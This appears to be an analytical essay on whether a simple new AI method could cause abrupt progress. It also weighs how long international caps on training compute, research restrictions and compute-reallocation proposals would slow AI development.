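Byrnes argues that dependence on ideas could strengthen the risk argument. If language models can't become superintelligent and the missing method is simple, its discovery could lead to far more abrupt progress than continued scaling would. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that getting the new kind of AI from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks the transition would take at most about two years, and possibly almost no time.

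He expects most of the work to come before those first results. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text. A system that had to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, and any method that finally brought it to human level could probably take it further with little extra effort. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it much better took little more work.

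Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by arguing that some simple ideas are hard to find. Nobody put wheels on suitcases until long after it was possible, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. However, Mythos Preview has already rediscovered most of the key insights behind one machine learning project.

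Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers brought the transformer close to its best possible efficiency fairly quickly, apart from the mistake that DeepMind corrected. If that is typical, a new kind of AI would also mature quickly, though he doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence. The transformer was useful almost at once, but GPT-3 came nearly three years later and took tens of thousands of times as much compute as the original transformer. Byrnes expects the new method to need little data or compute, so it wouldn't face the same delay, but this is conjecture about an algorithm that nobody has found.

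### How long a cap on training compute would hold

Several groups want governments to limit training compute, so that nobody trains a dangerous model before people know how to make it safe. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the two caps at 10²⁷ would allow another model of its size.

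Better methods gradually weaken any fixed cap on compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an estimate they take from Ho and colleagues. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging from threefold to 60-fold, and argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

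The rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect today. Before a run at the cap can match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves with today's methods, efficiency has to improve a thousandfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $r$ every year, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln r}$$

years. The table shows the result for several estimates, including the guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

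| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the cap allows a match |
|---|---|---|
| Average for catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 60 times | 1.7 |
| Guess for all of training (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 3.0 |
| Assumption in the draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP (Forethought) | 1.9 times | 10.8 |
| Small models trained on fixed text (Gundlach) | 1.6 times | 14.7 |

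Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high under a cap, because much of the measured progress came from methods that became more valuable as training runs grew. Using the MIT study's first set of figures, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better chips.

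A cap would also reduce the benefit of new inventions of this kind. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in compute. If a new invention scaled at the same rate and tripled efficiency at 10²⁴ FLOP, it would improve efficiency about 44 times at 10²⁷. Developers capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would get only the threefold gain.

Experiments on small models support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the largest models in the MIT study used about seven orders of magnitude less compute than the cap in the draft treaty. The evidence on post-training is weaker. Epoch AI thinks human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the value of such methods grows strongly with scale, but concedes that nobody has shown this conclusively. The claim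 that future inventions will follow the same pattern is conjecture.

Even if all of this is right, the cap may not be low enough to block methods that already exist. Reasoning training may need a strong model, but Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times the treaty's limit.

Better data could weaken a cap too, since filtering seems to help most at small budgets. The draft treaty would also let people keep using existing models, which could write training text for smaller ones. But Epoch AI notes that training on a larger model's output makes a developer more efficient without giving access to abilities beyond those of existing models. A cap might therefore soon fail to keep small models below today's frontier but work for much longer at keeping models from surpassing it, though nobody has tested this.

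### Whether a cap stops people from finding ideas

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute would make it harder both to benefit from new ideas and to discover them. An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), casts doubt on the effect on discovery. Barnett examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each original paper's experiments had needed. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight Nvidia H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

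A quarter of these ideas took almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of GPT-2's compute. So under a strict compute cap, researchers could still have found the transformer, the most valuable idea of the period, but they would have missed most of its benefit.

Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much each one helped, and left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Those tests matter because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says in a quote published by Epoch AI. The compute used to develop new ideas has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so caps on compute may slow discovery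 more then than they would have in the past.

### Restricting research while compute grows

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. According to Forethought, the plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work well if the value of important inventions grows with compute, because more compute would make good ideas harder to miss and make some previously useless ideas useful.

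With the transformer's slope, an invention's advantage would grow about 200-fold over that period. An idea that tripled efficiency in 2026 would improve it more than 600-fold by the end of the period. This extrapolates far beyond any measurement, but it shows why delaying a discovery could make it easier to notice and more disruptive.

Governments could still enforce rules about which methods companies use. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. Scher and colleagues also think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so officials could interview them. Even if an idea is obvious, a company gains little from it if it can't use it without being caught. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger against voluntary restraint or loose rules than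 against strict inspection of the largest data centres.

If ideas bring most of their benefit at small scale, the policy conclusions reverse. A cap on compute would fail sooner, because developers could keep improving models without larger runs. Restricting research would be more effective, even as compute grew, because larger experiments wouldn't make missing ideas more obvious or more valuable. But the restrictions would be hard to enforce, since people could do the research on a few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that improvements that work without much compute bring gains of up to 3.5 times, but that the most valuable improvements depend on compute. It concluded that restricting access to chips can slow AI progress but not stop it.

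Another option is to limit the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, with independent checks, and move most of the compute used for capabilities research to other work, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Such a limit works best if finding and testing good ideas takes a lot of compute. The innovations that Barnett studied suggest that companies would still find many good ideas under the limit.

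None of these measures would help much against the kind of AI that Byrnes expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that someone could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, for example, is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little for the draft treaty to require monitoring. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it. Byrnes also considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who experiment with tiny models and publish the results. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would fail if a new approach of this kind succeeded, which is one of their reasons for restricting research before anyone finds it.
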